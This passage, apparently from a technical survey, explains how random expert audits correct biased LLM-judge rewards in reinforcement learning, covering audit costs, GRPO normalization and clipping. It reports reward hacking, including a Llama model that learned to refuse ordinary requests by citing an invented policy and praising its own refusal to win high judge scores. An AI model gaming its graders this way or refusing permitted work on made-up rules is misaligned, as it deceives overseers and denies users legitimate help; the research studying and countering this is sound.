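*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a good enough judge could make the minimum unnecessary for websites that rank language models by asking people to compare the models' answers. The website chooses which two models to show based on earlier votes, and an automated judge predicts votes on many other prompts. The estimate weights each human vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair.

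They prove that if this probability shrinks to zero for some pair, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual pace, where quadrupling the rounds halves the error. This holds even if the estimate uses the judge, as long as human votes are partly unpredictable. A better judge lowers the probability needed for a given precision, so the website can show expensive models less often. In simulations, this cut costs by up to 53%.

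### How many audits are worth paying for

So far the budget has been 100 audits for 1,000 outputs. A developer with a fixed amount of money can also choose the ratio of audits to outputs. Auditing a smaller share of the outputs leaves money for more of them but makes each reward noisier.

Let judging an output cost 1 and auditing it cost 100, and ignore the cost of writing it. With a uniform audit probability p, each output costs 1 + 100p on average. Write V for the variance of T, which is 0.25 in the running example, and M for the mean squared residual, which is 0.1. The variance of a single reward is V − M + M/p. For a given amount of money, the variance of the batch average is then proportional to

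(1 + 100p) × (V − M + M/p)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on p. One is 100p(V − M), which grows with p, and the other is M/p, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best rate is

p = √(M / (100(V − M))) = √(0.1/15) ≈ 8.2%

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves this rule for any two costs. Auditing 8.2% of outputs costs the developer about half as much as a full audit of equal precision. Any rate between 4% and 16% raises the variance by at most about 5%, so the exact rate hardly matters. The cost of writing the outputs matters more. If writing and judging an output together cost 5 instead of 1, the best rate rises to 18%.

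Auditing everything is best when the judge is poor or the expert is cheap. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, this happens once M/V reaches the cost of an audit divided by the combined cost of an audit and a judgment. Here that means M = 0.2475, or a judge that is right only about 75% of the time. Their formula includes the judge's cost even when p = 1, although nobody needs a judge if an expert checks every output. Without that cost, auditing everything becomes the best choice at a somewhat lower M. With the 90% judge, it is cheaper when an audit costs less than about 4.4 times as much as a judgment.

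Combining the cost calculation with the square-root rule gives audit probabilities of 5.8% for outputs where the judge's confidence is high and 14% where it is low, and saves another 15% of the money. In practice, this extra saving depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, using a small model as the judge and the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts as the expert. For a typical error of 0.05, their targeted method cost about 40% as much as using expert verdicts alone.

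Most of that gain came from using the judge at all, since targeting audits added fairly little over a well-chosen uniform audit rate. Targeting also helped little on a question-answering dataset with human labels, where the judge's stated uncertainty varied little. It helped much more when the researchers kept only the quarter of prompts with the highest judge confidence and the quarter with the lowest. A rule that used the judge's true errors would often have done far better, so the confidence scores limited how much targeting helped.

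### Checking only the doubtful outputs

Many training methods instead send every low-confidence case to the stronger scorer and accept the weaker scorer's score for the rest, without random sampling or weighting.

In the running example, this would mean auditing all 200 unsure outputs and none of the 800 sure ones. The expert would correct 60 of the judge's 100 errors, so 96% of the final scores would be right. Replacing the scores of 200 randomly chosen outputs would correct only 20 errors and bring accuracy to 92%. The corrected reward with the square-root rule and 200 audits is unbiased but has an audit noise of 0.32. The doubtful-only rule has a mean squared error of 0.04, so its score for any single output is usually closer to the expert's.

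In training, though, the remaining 40 errors don't average out over many outputs the way noise does. If half of them are hacks, those 20 get full reward in every batch. Auditing more low-confidence outputs can't help, because the judge scores these hacks with high confidence.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a system from two automated scorers. A fast reward model compares pairs of answers and estimates how far each pair lies from its training data. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model, and uses its choice. The table shows how often the combined system picked the better answer on two benchmarks when it sent a little over 40% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

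| Test | Fast model only | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Slow model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 44.9% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Sending uncertain pairs to the slow model clearly works better than sending random ones, but it still misses many errors. On the hard subset, which tests whether a scorer prefers better content over a more appealing style, the fast model does worse than chance. Even when over 40% of all the benchmark's pairs go to the slow model, the system scores almost 14 points below the slow model alone on that subset. Many of the fast model's mistakes about style are on pairs that resemble its training data, so they aren't flagged as uncertain.

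The gains in training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, a model trained with the fast scorer alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending about 18% of pairs to the slow model raised this to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen for uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random. Sending about 6% at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than sending none. This suggests that differences of a point or two could be chance. The random version also replaced the fast scorer's scores without applying the weight 1/p, so the experiment doesn't test the corrected reward.

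*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to human labels. A language model first labels every pair in a dataset, and a reward model learns from those labels. People then check pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label it was trained on or agrees only weakly. The method flips the label without human review where the disagreement is strongest. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as a full set of human labels, with 6 to 7% of the human effort. Models trained on them outperformed models trained on the full human set.

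This works when the language model labels most pairs correctly and its labeling errors are exceptions to the pattern. If it consistently prefers confident-sounding answers, for example, the reward model learns the same preference and agrees with the wrong labels. The only human check of the pairs with strong agreement covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a language model that has badly misunderstood the task. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten checks. If 5% of the labels were wrong, even ten checks would find no error 60% of the time. The dataset is fixed, though, so the model being trained can't start writing more of the answers that nobody checks.

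Reinforcement learning can collapse when a model is rewarded for its own wrong answers, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained models on mathematics problems without answer keys, having the model answer each problem several times and counting its most common answer as correct. Scores improved at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the majority answers became less and less accurate, because training reinforced wrong answers and made them more common. When the researchers excluded the problems with wrong majority answers, training stayed stable.

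They then supplied true answers for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing them. One method picked the problems with the highest entropy, where the model's answers disagreed most. Another, called Oracle, used the true answers to find the problems where a correction would change the advantages most. The size of that change depends on more than whether the majority is wrong. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right, the correction reverses every advantage. If all eight are wrong, it sets the advantages to zero, which is half as large a change.

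The paper's own method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are reliable and how much a correction would change the advantages. It keeps the majority answers predicted to be most reliable, obtains true answers for the problems with the largest predicted changes, and drops the remaining problems from training. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

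| Source of the answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, Oracle | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing by entropy did about as well as choosing at random, and neither was much better than having no true answers. A problem on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer has low entropy, so choosing by entropy never selects it. Random choice selects some of these problems, but without the weight 1/p it leaves 80% of the average error in place. For all four ways of choosing, training only on the 20% of problems with true answers worked better than keeping the majority answers for the rest, so CARE's advantage seems to come partly from discarding data.

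CARE gets new true answers only for problems whose majority answer the classifier distrusts, so if the classifier wrongly trusts some kind of answer, no new label will correct it. A small random audit of the trusted cases would expose such errors. In the running example, checking 2% of the sure outputs takes 16 audits per batch. After 50 batches, the expert would have checked 800 outputs and found about 40 errors, enough to estimate the judge's error rate on these outputs at roughly 5% and to see what the errors have in common.

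## What a systematically biased judge does to training

Whether a judge's errors damage training depends less on how many there are than on how they vary between outputs. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no damage, but a judge that is right 99% of the time can still teach a model to cheat if its few errors all reward the same trick.

This follows from the policy gradient. Under a full audit, the expected gradient is the average of T × s over everything the model might write, where s is again the gradient of an output's log-probability. Under the judge alone, it is the average of J × s. Subtracting one from the other gives

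bias of the judge-only gradient = average of (J − T) × s

The average of s is zero, so subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. For the same reason, an error biases the gradient only if it differs between outputs for the same prompt.

### Four kinds of error

If the judge adds 0.3 to every score, J − T is 0.3 everywhere, and the bias is 0.3 × 0 = 0. The bias is also zero when the offset differs between prompts, as long as it is the same for all answers to a given prompt. For example, the judge can be lenient on medical questions and strict on legal ones. The corrected reward is also unbiased in these cases, but the offset makes it noisier, because each audit has to cancel the extra 0.3 with a correction of −3. In the running example, this raises the audit noise from 0.9 to 1.71. Centring the judge's score with averages from earlier audits removes the extra noise.

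In a second case, the judge errs purely at random, accepting a wrong output with probability a and rejecting a correct one with probability b. Its average score for an output is then a + (1 − a − b)T. As with careless experts, this shrinks the gradient, here by the factor 1 − a − b, without changing its direction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove this for Dr. GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. In ordinary GRPO, random errors usually shrink the updates further because they inflate the standard deviation. When 95% of outputs are correct and both error rates are 10%, their formula gives updates about half as long as an error-free judge would produce.

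Shorter updates can still do harm when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers add one, and a weakened reward counts for less against that penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then settles at a lower accuracy, however long it runs. They also flipped correct verdicts at random while training Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model reached 74.3% with clean rewards, 69.4% with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and 48.4% with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, which leaves a tenth of the signal. The corrected reward restores the full signal on average but adds noise from the audits.

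Few judges err purely at random, though. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 to any answer above a certain length, and let L be 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. The bias is then 0.2 times the average of L × s, which is the gradient of the share of long answers. Judge-only training therefore maximizes

average expert score + 0.2 × share of long answers

If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 100% while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, the judge's average score still goes up by 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. Hacks have the same effect. When scores are 0 or 1, the bias is the gradient of the share of hacks minus the gradient of the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. Training therefore makes hacks more common and discourages the kinds of correct answer that the judge wrongly rejects. The corrected reward removes this bias on average, even if nobody knows which feature caused it.

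The expert shares the last kind of error, as with the fabricated citations, so neither the corrected reward nor a full audit removes it.

| Error | Judge alone | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | No bias | No bias, but extra noise unless the score is centred |
| Random, at the same rates for all outputs | Right direction, shorter updates | No bias, audit noise |
| Tied to a feature of the output | Training favours the feature | No bias, audit noise |
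| Shared by the expert | Training favours the error | Same as the judge alone |

### Hacks that no audit catches

A hack's corrected reward averages 0, but if the expert audits each output with probability p = 0.1, nine hacks in ten still receive a reward of 1. In a run with 256 outputs per step, of which 1% are hacks, each output has a 0.1% chance of being a hack that the expert audits. The chance that a step contains no audited hack is 0.999^256, or 77%. In about three steps out of four, therefore, every hack in the batch receives the same reward as a correct answer.

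| Share of hacks | Hacks per step | Steps in which no hack is audited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 97% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 77% |
| 10% | 26 | 8% |

If a hack spreads, the expert catches it more often, which makes the correction more dependable. A rare hack can go unpunished for a while. When hacks make up 1% of answers, the expert finds none in about 8% of ten-step stretches. Over 100 steps, the model writes about 256 hacks, and the expert audits about 26 of them. The total reward for the 256 hacks averages 0 with a standard deviation of 48, whereas 256 correct answers would receive 256. The later penalties don't exactly undo the earlier rewards, because the model has changed.

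Training also changes how often the judge is wrong. When scores are 0 or 1 and p = 0.1, the audit noise is nine times the judge's error rate on the model's current outputs. If that rate is 10% in tests before training, the audit noise is 0.9. If the model then drifts toward a style that the judge scores wrongly 25% of the time, the noise rises to 2.25, and the raw judge is no better than a constant score of 0.5. The reward stays unbiased, but the judge no longer saves the expert time that justified using it.

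A judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured Youden's index, which is the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The index is 0.8 in the running example. On biology questions from the test MMLU-Pro, the judge Gemma 4 31B had an index of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. For a second judge, Mistral Large, the figures were 0.38 and 0.09. The differences were much smaller on mathematics questions. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B are separate models, not two stages of one training run, but a long run can also change a model's answers a great deal.

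The audits show whether this is happening. At 26 audits per step, 20 steps provide about 500 recent residuals, which is enough to estimate the current error rate to within about three percentage points.

### Models trained on fixed judges

Length is the best-known feature that judges overrate. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues counted how many answers to health questions reached a limit of 4,000 characters. Before training, 4.2% did. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. The model trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores got 0.208 in this test, below the untrained model's 0.266. Cut-off answers probably explain much of the gap, since the trained model beat the untrained one when the limit was higher.

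A length penalty during training with GPT-4o mini reduced the share of answers at the length limit from 43% to 0.2%, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. Such a penalty works once somebody has noticed the problem, but a developer needs a new one for each way of exploiting the judge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the trusted score over long training runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the model gpt-oss-120b as the expert, or "gold standard". It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores and act as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then kept each judge fixed and used its scores to train other models for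 up to 1,200 steps.

Most models trained with judges that scored immediately eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although with larger judges the scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the fall.

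With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and they rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. In every answer, it cited an invented policy that banned that exact request, marked the response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal as correct.

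The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already contained rules against manipulative answers. The trick still worked after the researchers added rules aimed at it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The study didn't test audits, but its two results correspond to two of the kinds of error above. The simpler judges made mistakes that gpt-oss-120b didn't make, so random audits by gpt-oss-120b would have revealed large residuals. The reasoning judges trained the model to use a trick that gpt-oss-120b also rated highly, so the same audits would have confirmed the high rewards. People who read the answers saw the trick, so audits in this case would need a different expert.

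A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how training on that judge would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest of the simpler judges scored 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric, and models trained on either version ended up exploiting it. The smallest reasoning judge in these runs scored only 85.9, yet models trained on it kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. A judge of the same size that hadn't been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.1, and training on it failed as it had with the simpler judges. The test answers came from other models, before any model had learned to exploit a judge.

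Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a milder mismatch. Their judges scored each rubric item in one of two ways, as true or false or from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the 0-to-10 scores agreed with the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false scores did in all four settings. Training on the 0-to-10 scores still produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, though most differences were under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that finer scores leave fewer ties within a group.

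### Why the training record cannot reveal hacks

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that a developer will detect hacks from the rewards and updates alone, without an expert. They study a fixed automatic check that gives 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct output. The model follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in infinitely small steps, so acceptance never falls.

They first ask when hacks gain on correct outputs, even though both earn the same reward. Let C and H be the shares of correct outputs and hacks among everything the model writes, so that the acceptance rate is A = C + H, and let h = H/A. Write s_C, s_H and s_N for the average of s over correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs. Then

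growth rate of log(H/C) = A(1 − A) × [(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_N) + h × |s_H − s_C|²]

The first term in the brackets is positive if the change that turns rejected outputs into correct ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of hacks. In the simplest case, a prompt has one output of each kind, each with its own adjustable parameter. The growth rate is then (1 − A)(H − C), so whichever of the two accepted outputs is more common increases its lead over the other.

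In a small simulation, two thirds of outputs passed the check at the start. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted outputs, accuracy rose. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Acceptance rose in all three cases, so the reward curve alone wouldn't have distinguished them.

The impossibility proof compares a situation in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are hacks. The check gives the same verdicts in both, so with the same random draws, training produces the same outputs, rewards, gradients and parameters. Any alarm that uses only this training record goes off in both situations or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

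Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help either. However the accepted outputs are divided into correct ones and hacks, swapping the two labels leaves the record unchanged, so a monitor that identifies a hack correctly under one labelling is wrong under the other. Similarly, an automatic adjustment that makes hacks rarer under one labelling makes correct outputs rarer under the other. Penalties that keep the model close to its starting point therefore can't be guaranteed to help. They can even bring hacks back if the model has become more accurate than it was at the start.

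These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible labelling. A monitor that reads the outputs and has some information about the task can still succeed, because that information rules out some labellings, and audits provide such information directly.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the update instead of the reward. Their *projected audit correction* has four steps:

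1. Estimate g, the gradient of the acceptance rate, from the check's verdicts.
2. Estimate k, the gradient of the share of hacks, from the audits. Each audited hack contributes s/p, and every other output contributes nothing.
3. Remove the part of k that points along g, which leaves v = k − (g·k/|g|²)g.
4. Subtract λv from the ordinary update, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The third step protects correct answers. Hacks and correct answers depend on the same parameters, so making hacks less likely can make correct answers less likely too. Since v is perpendicular to g, subtracting v leaves the acceptance rate unchanged for a small step. Accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct answers.

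Without the third step and with λ = 1, the update is g − k, the same as under the corrected reward when only accepted outputs are audited. A larger λ would change the goal. At λ = 2, a hack's average reward is −1, which is lower than the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. The projection also changes the update's direction, so the projected update generally doesn't match the update from a full audit, even on average.

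The guarantee for the projected method bounds the share of hacks among accepted outputs:

share at time t ≤ e^(−λκt) × initial share + (D/4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is an upper limit on how strongly the ordinary update favours hacks over correct outputs, and κ measures how effective the correction is. The initial share fades, and a stronger correction leaves a smaller remainder. The proof assumes the fixed check and exact gradients described above, and accurate audits that cover every hack the model might write during the period. It also requires v to stay large enough throughout, a condition that fails if hacks and acceptance depend on the parameters in exactly the same way. Partial audits can also work, but only while the direction they give still opposes hacks in general.

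To see whether the method works outside these conditions, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a toy task. The model receives six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits, and it must write the resulting 12 digits. The check covers only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint that is right in the last two digits but wrong somewhere before them, so copying it is a hack that passes the check. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples: 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check.

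Each run had 20 rounds of 16 outputs, or 320 in total. The table gives averages over five runs, as percentages of the outputs on new combinations of digits and tables. "Unprojected" means the method skipped the third step.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
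| Projected | All | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected | Half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Projected | A quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Unprojected | All | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Unprojected | Half | 99.1 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| Unprojected | A quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Ordinary GRPO got almost all of its outputs accepted by copying the hint. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs, only 72 audits per run, reversed this result. The projection helped early in training but made no clear difference by the end. With full audits, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, yet the unprojected version finished slightly ahead at every audit rate.

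The software rescaled every correction to at least the length of the ordinary update, so even the unprojected version doesn't exactly match the corrected reward. One audited hack therefore triggered as large a correction as five would have. This strengthens the corrections from sparse audits, but the update no longer equals, on average, the update from a full audit.

The task also suited auditing because it had one obvious hack, which made up 39% of outputs at the start. If hacks were spread evenly over the prompts, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs would miss every hack in about one in five early rounds, compared with three in four steps in the earlier example with 1% hacks and p = 0.1. The experiment shows that a few dozen audits can stop a common hack from taking over, but it doesn't test rare hacks or a check that rejects correct answers.

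### Corrections that assume known error rates

If a judge's error rates were known, a developer could correct its scores with arithmetic and stop auditing. The method comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a and b as the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs,

estimated share correct = (share accepted − a) / (1 − a − b)

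In the running example this gives (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5, the right answer.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference, which needs no error rates, also has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. With 100 labelled outputs and 900 others in the running example, their formulas give a variance of 0.00184 for Rogan–Gladen and 0.00128 for prediction-powered inference. If the judge is right only 70% of the time, the variances rise to 0.0149 and 0.0033. The Rogan–Gladen variance rises so much because the formula divides by the gap 1 − a − b, which is then only 0.4, and this magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

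El Mansouri and colleagues apply the same correction to each reward:

corrected score = (J − a) / (1 − a − b)

Before training, they estimate a single pair of rates from 20% of the dataset. They create wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions or inserting bugs into correct code. With one reward model as the judge, they measured a = 0.02 and b = 0.39, and the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, where the judge accepted 53% of the wrong answers, one model gained 1.5 points and another gained 0.1.

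The correction produces these gains without telling hacks and correct answers apart. In the running example, every accepted output gets 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and every rejected one gets −0.125. Correct outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as intended. But a hack that the judge always accepts earns 1.125 every time, the same as an accepted correct answer. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes *a*, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number. This has the same effect as taking larger steps and weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that ordinary GRPO cancels the correction altogether, so their GRPO version also changes the divisor.

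One of their results suggests that the size of the updates matters by itself. With random errors of 10% and 20%, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while training on perfect rewards reached only 65.7%. Recovering the clean gradient can't by itself explain why the corrected model did better than the one trained on perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization.

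The Rogan–Gladen correction also gives wrong estimates when the judge's error rates change during training. Suppose the model in the running example still gets half its answers right, but hacks have grown from 50 to 250 per thousand outputs. The judge now accepts 450 correct outputs and 250 wrong ones. With the old error rates, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, so accuracy appears to have risen to 75% when it is still 50%. Adding the average residual, now (50 − 250)/1,000 = −0.2, to the acceptance rate of 0.7 gives the correct value of 0.5.

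Fiedler shows that measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another model can reverse a comparison. In one MMLU-Pro comparison, the estimate put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. The formula divides by the gap, so with a gap of 0.18, a mismatch of one point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of more than five points in the estimated accuracy. In Fiedler's simulations, shared error rates could make the comparison worse than using the judge's raw scores. Estimates stayed reliable when they used expert labels for each model's own answers, which fresh audits of every batch provide during training.

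## Applying the correction in group-based training

GRPO turns the rewards in a group into advantages, and a developer can apply the audit correction before or after this step. Correcting the rewards first works if the software only subtracts the group mean, because the average advantages then match those of a full audit. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so training can keep reinforcing hacks even though every corrected reward is unbiased.

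### How the division weakens a correction

In the earlier group of four, output a is correct, b is a hack, and the judge rejects the wrong outputs c and d. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 if the expert doesn't audit b, and 1, −9, 0, 0 if the expert does. Subtracting the mean gave the hack an average advantage of −0.25, as it should. With the division, the advantages are:

| Output | b not audited | b audited | Average at p = 0.1 | Using the expert's scores |
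|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (correct) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| b (hack) | 0.87 | −1.49 | 0.63 | −0.5 |
| c (wrong) | −0.87 | 0.43 | −0.74 | −0.5 |
| d (wrong) | −0.87 | 0.43 | −0.74 | −0.5 |

The reward of −9 raises the group's standard deviation from 0.58 to 4.69, and dividing by 4.69 removes most of the penalty's extra strength. As a result, training now reinforces the hack on average, three quarters as strongly as it reinforces the correct answer.

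A heavier penalty wouldn't help. Li and colleagues prove that no normalized advantage in a group of K outputs can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −1.5 for a group of four. As one output's reward falls toward minus infinity, its advantage approaches this limit and every other output's advantage approaches 1/√K, even for unaudited hacks. At p = 0.01, an audited hack would get a reward of −99, but its advantage would still be about −1.5, and this would happen in only one draw out of a hundred.

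Ordinary pass/fail rewards don't have this problem. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign* that if every reward is 0 or 1, the division changes the size of a prompt's expected update but not its direction. This result can fail with three different reward values. In their counterexample, a model chooses with equal probability among answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and training compares two at a time. The answer with reward 1 is below the average of 4/3, so its score should fall. The normalized update leaves its score unchanged on average, because in a group of two the division preserves which answer did better but not by how much.

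Random rewards cause a related error. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) compares an action that always earns 0.9 with one that earns 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise. The model starts by choosing each half the time. In groups of 2 to 16, the normalized update favours the second action on average because it usually earns slightly more, even though its average reward is lower. Subtracting only the mean gives the right direction at every group size. The second action resembles a hack under random audits, which usually scores one point more than an ordinary wrong answer but occasionally scores nine points less.

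### The eight-output example

Li and colleagues call their version of the corrected reward "per-item inverse-propensity weighting". Every output keeps the judge's score, unlike in the weighted-audit reward ZT/p. The judge is a weak check that gives a reward of a to outputs it accepts and b to well-formed outputs it rejects. An audited hack gets a + (c − a)/p, as before. The target c can equal b, the reward for an ordinary failure, or be set lower as a penalty.

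On one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a is 1.2, b is 0.2, the penalty c is −0.8 and the audit probability is 0.28. An audited hack gets 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94. For a group of eight with four hacks and four ordinary failures, they add up the advantages of the hacks and divide by the group size. They call the result the *hack mass*. If it is positive, training favours the hacks.

| Hacks caught | Probability | Hack mass, with division | Hack mass, mean subtracted only |
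|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.468 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.083 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.212 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.330 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.54 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.25 |
| Full audit | | −0.468 | −0.25 |

Without the division, each hack the expert catches lowers the hack mass by the same amount, so its average equals that of a full audit. With the division, one caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks in its group still get +0.59 each. The corrections no longer outweigh the 27% of cases in which the expert catches nothing, so the average is slightly positive, whereas a full audit would give −0.468.

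Because of the division, it also matters whether outputs in a group are audited together or separately. In Gupta's example, groups of 64 give the right direction if each output has its own audit draw, but the wrong direction if the whole group shares one. Li and colleagues found that the better arrangement depends on the penalty. With a very heavy fixed penalty of −11.5, hacking at the end of training was 32 to 39 points lower when single outputs were audited at random than when whole groups were audited at random at the same rate. With a penalty of 0, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

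### Clipping

Training software often caps extreme values so that a few outputs can't dominate an update. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), for instance, standardizes its debiased rewards within each group and then caps the advantages.

A cap on the corrected reward undoes the correction. In the running example, cutting an audited hack's reward from −9 to −1 changes its average from 0 to

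0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A matching cap at +1 hurts the correct outputs that the judge rejects. It cuts their reward of 10 to 1, which lowers their average from 1 to 0.1. Across the whole batch, the expert's 100 audits then widen the gap between correct and wrong outputs only from 0.8, with the judge alone, to 0.83.

The best-known clip in GRPO is less of a problem because it limits how far an output's probability can move from its value at sampling. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that it doesn't limit the advantage. Gradient clipping is a bigger problem because it shrinks a batch's whole gradient when the gradient's norm exceeds a limit. Batches with large audit corrections tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping weakens the corrections more than the uncorrected updates they are meant to cancel. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step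 using the size of recent gradients, are also nonlinear.

### Correcting the advantages instead

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a way to keep the division in a blog post of October 2026, *Audit the group, not the patch*. As Li and colleagues describe it, the expert audits whole groups and the software corrects the advantages:

corrected advantage = A_J + (Z/q)(A_F − A_J)

Here A_J is the output's normalized advantage from the judge's scores, and A_F is the normalized advantage it would have after a full audit of its group. Z is 1 if the expert audits the group, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise.

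The proof is the same as for the corrected reward. For a given batch, A_J and A_F are fixed numbers and only Z is random. Z/q averages 1, so the corrected advantage averages A_J + A_F − A_J = A_F. The division introduces no bias because the software does it when computing A_J and A_F, before Z enters the calculation.

In the group of four with q = 0.1, the hack's advantage is 0.87 without an audit and 0.87 + 10 × (−0.5 − 0.87) ≈ −12.8 with one, for an average of −0.5. In the eight-output example with q = 0.28, the hack mass is +0.468 without an audit and about −2.87 with one. Its average is −0.468, the same as under a full audit.

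The expert has to check every output in the selected group that could need a correction, because A_F depends on all of them. If q = p, the expected number of audits is the same as with single outputs. The training software's own normalization must also be turned off, or it would divide again by a standard deviation that depends on the audit. Subtracting the group mean again is harmless because the corrected advantages already sum to zero.

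A developer could also correct the rewards and skip dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced. But according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), this division adapts the step size to each prompt, so a developer who skips it loses that adaptation.

### The reflected penalty and the low-pass rule

Li and colleagues' own method gives up unbiasedness to reduce noise. It changes both the reward for a caught hack and the choice of what to audit.

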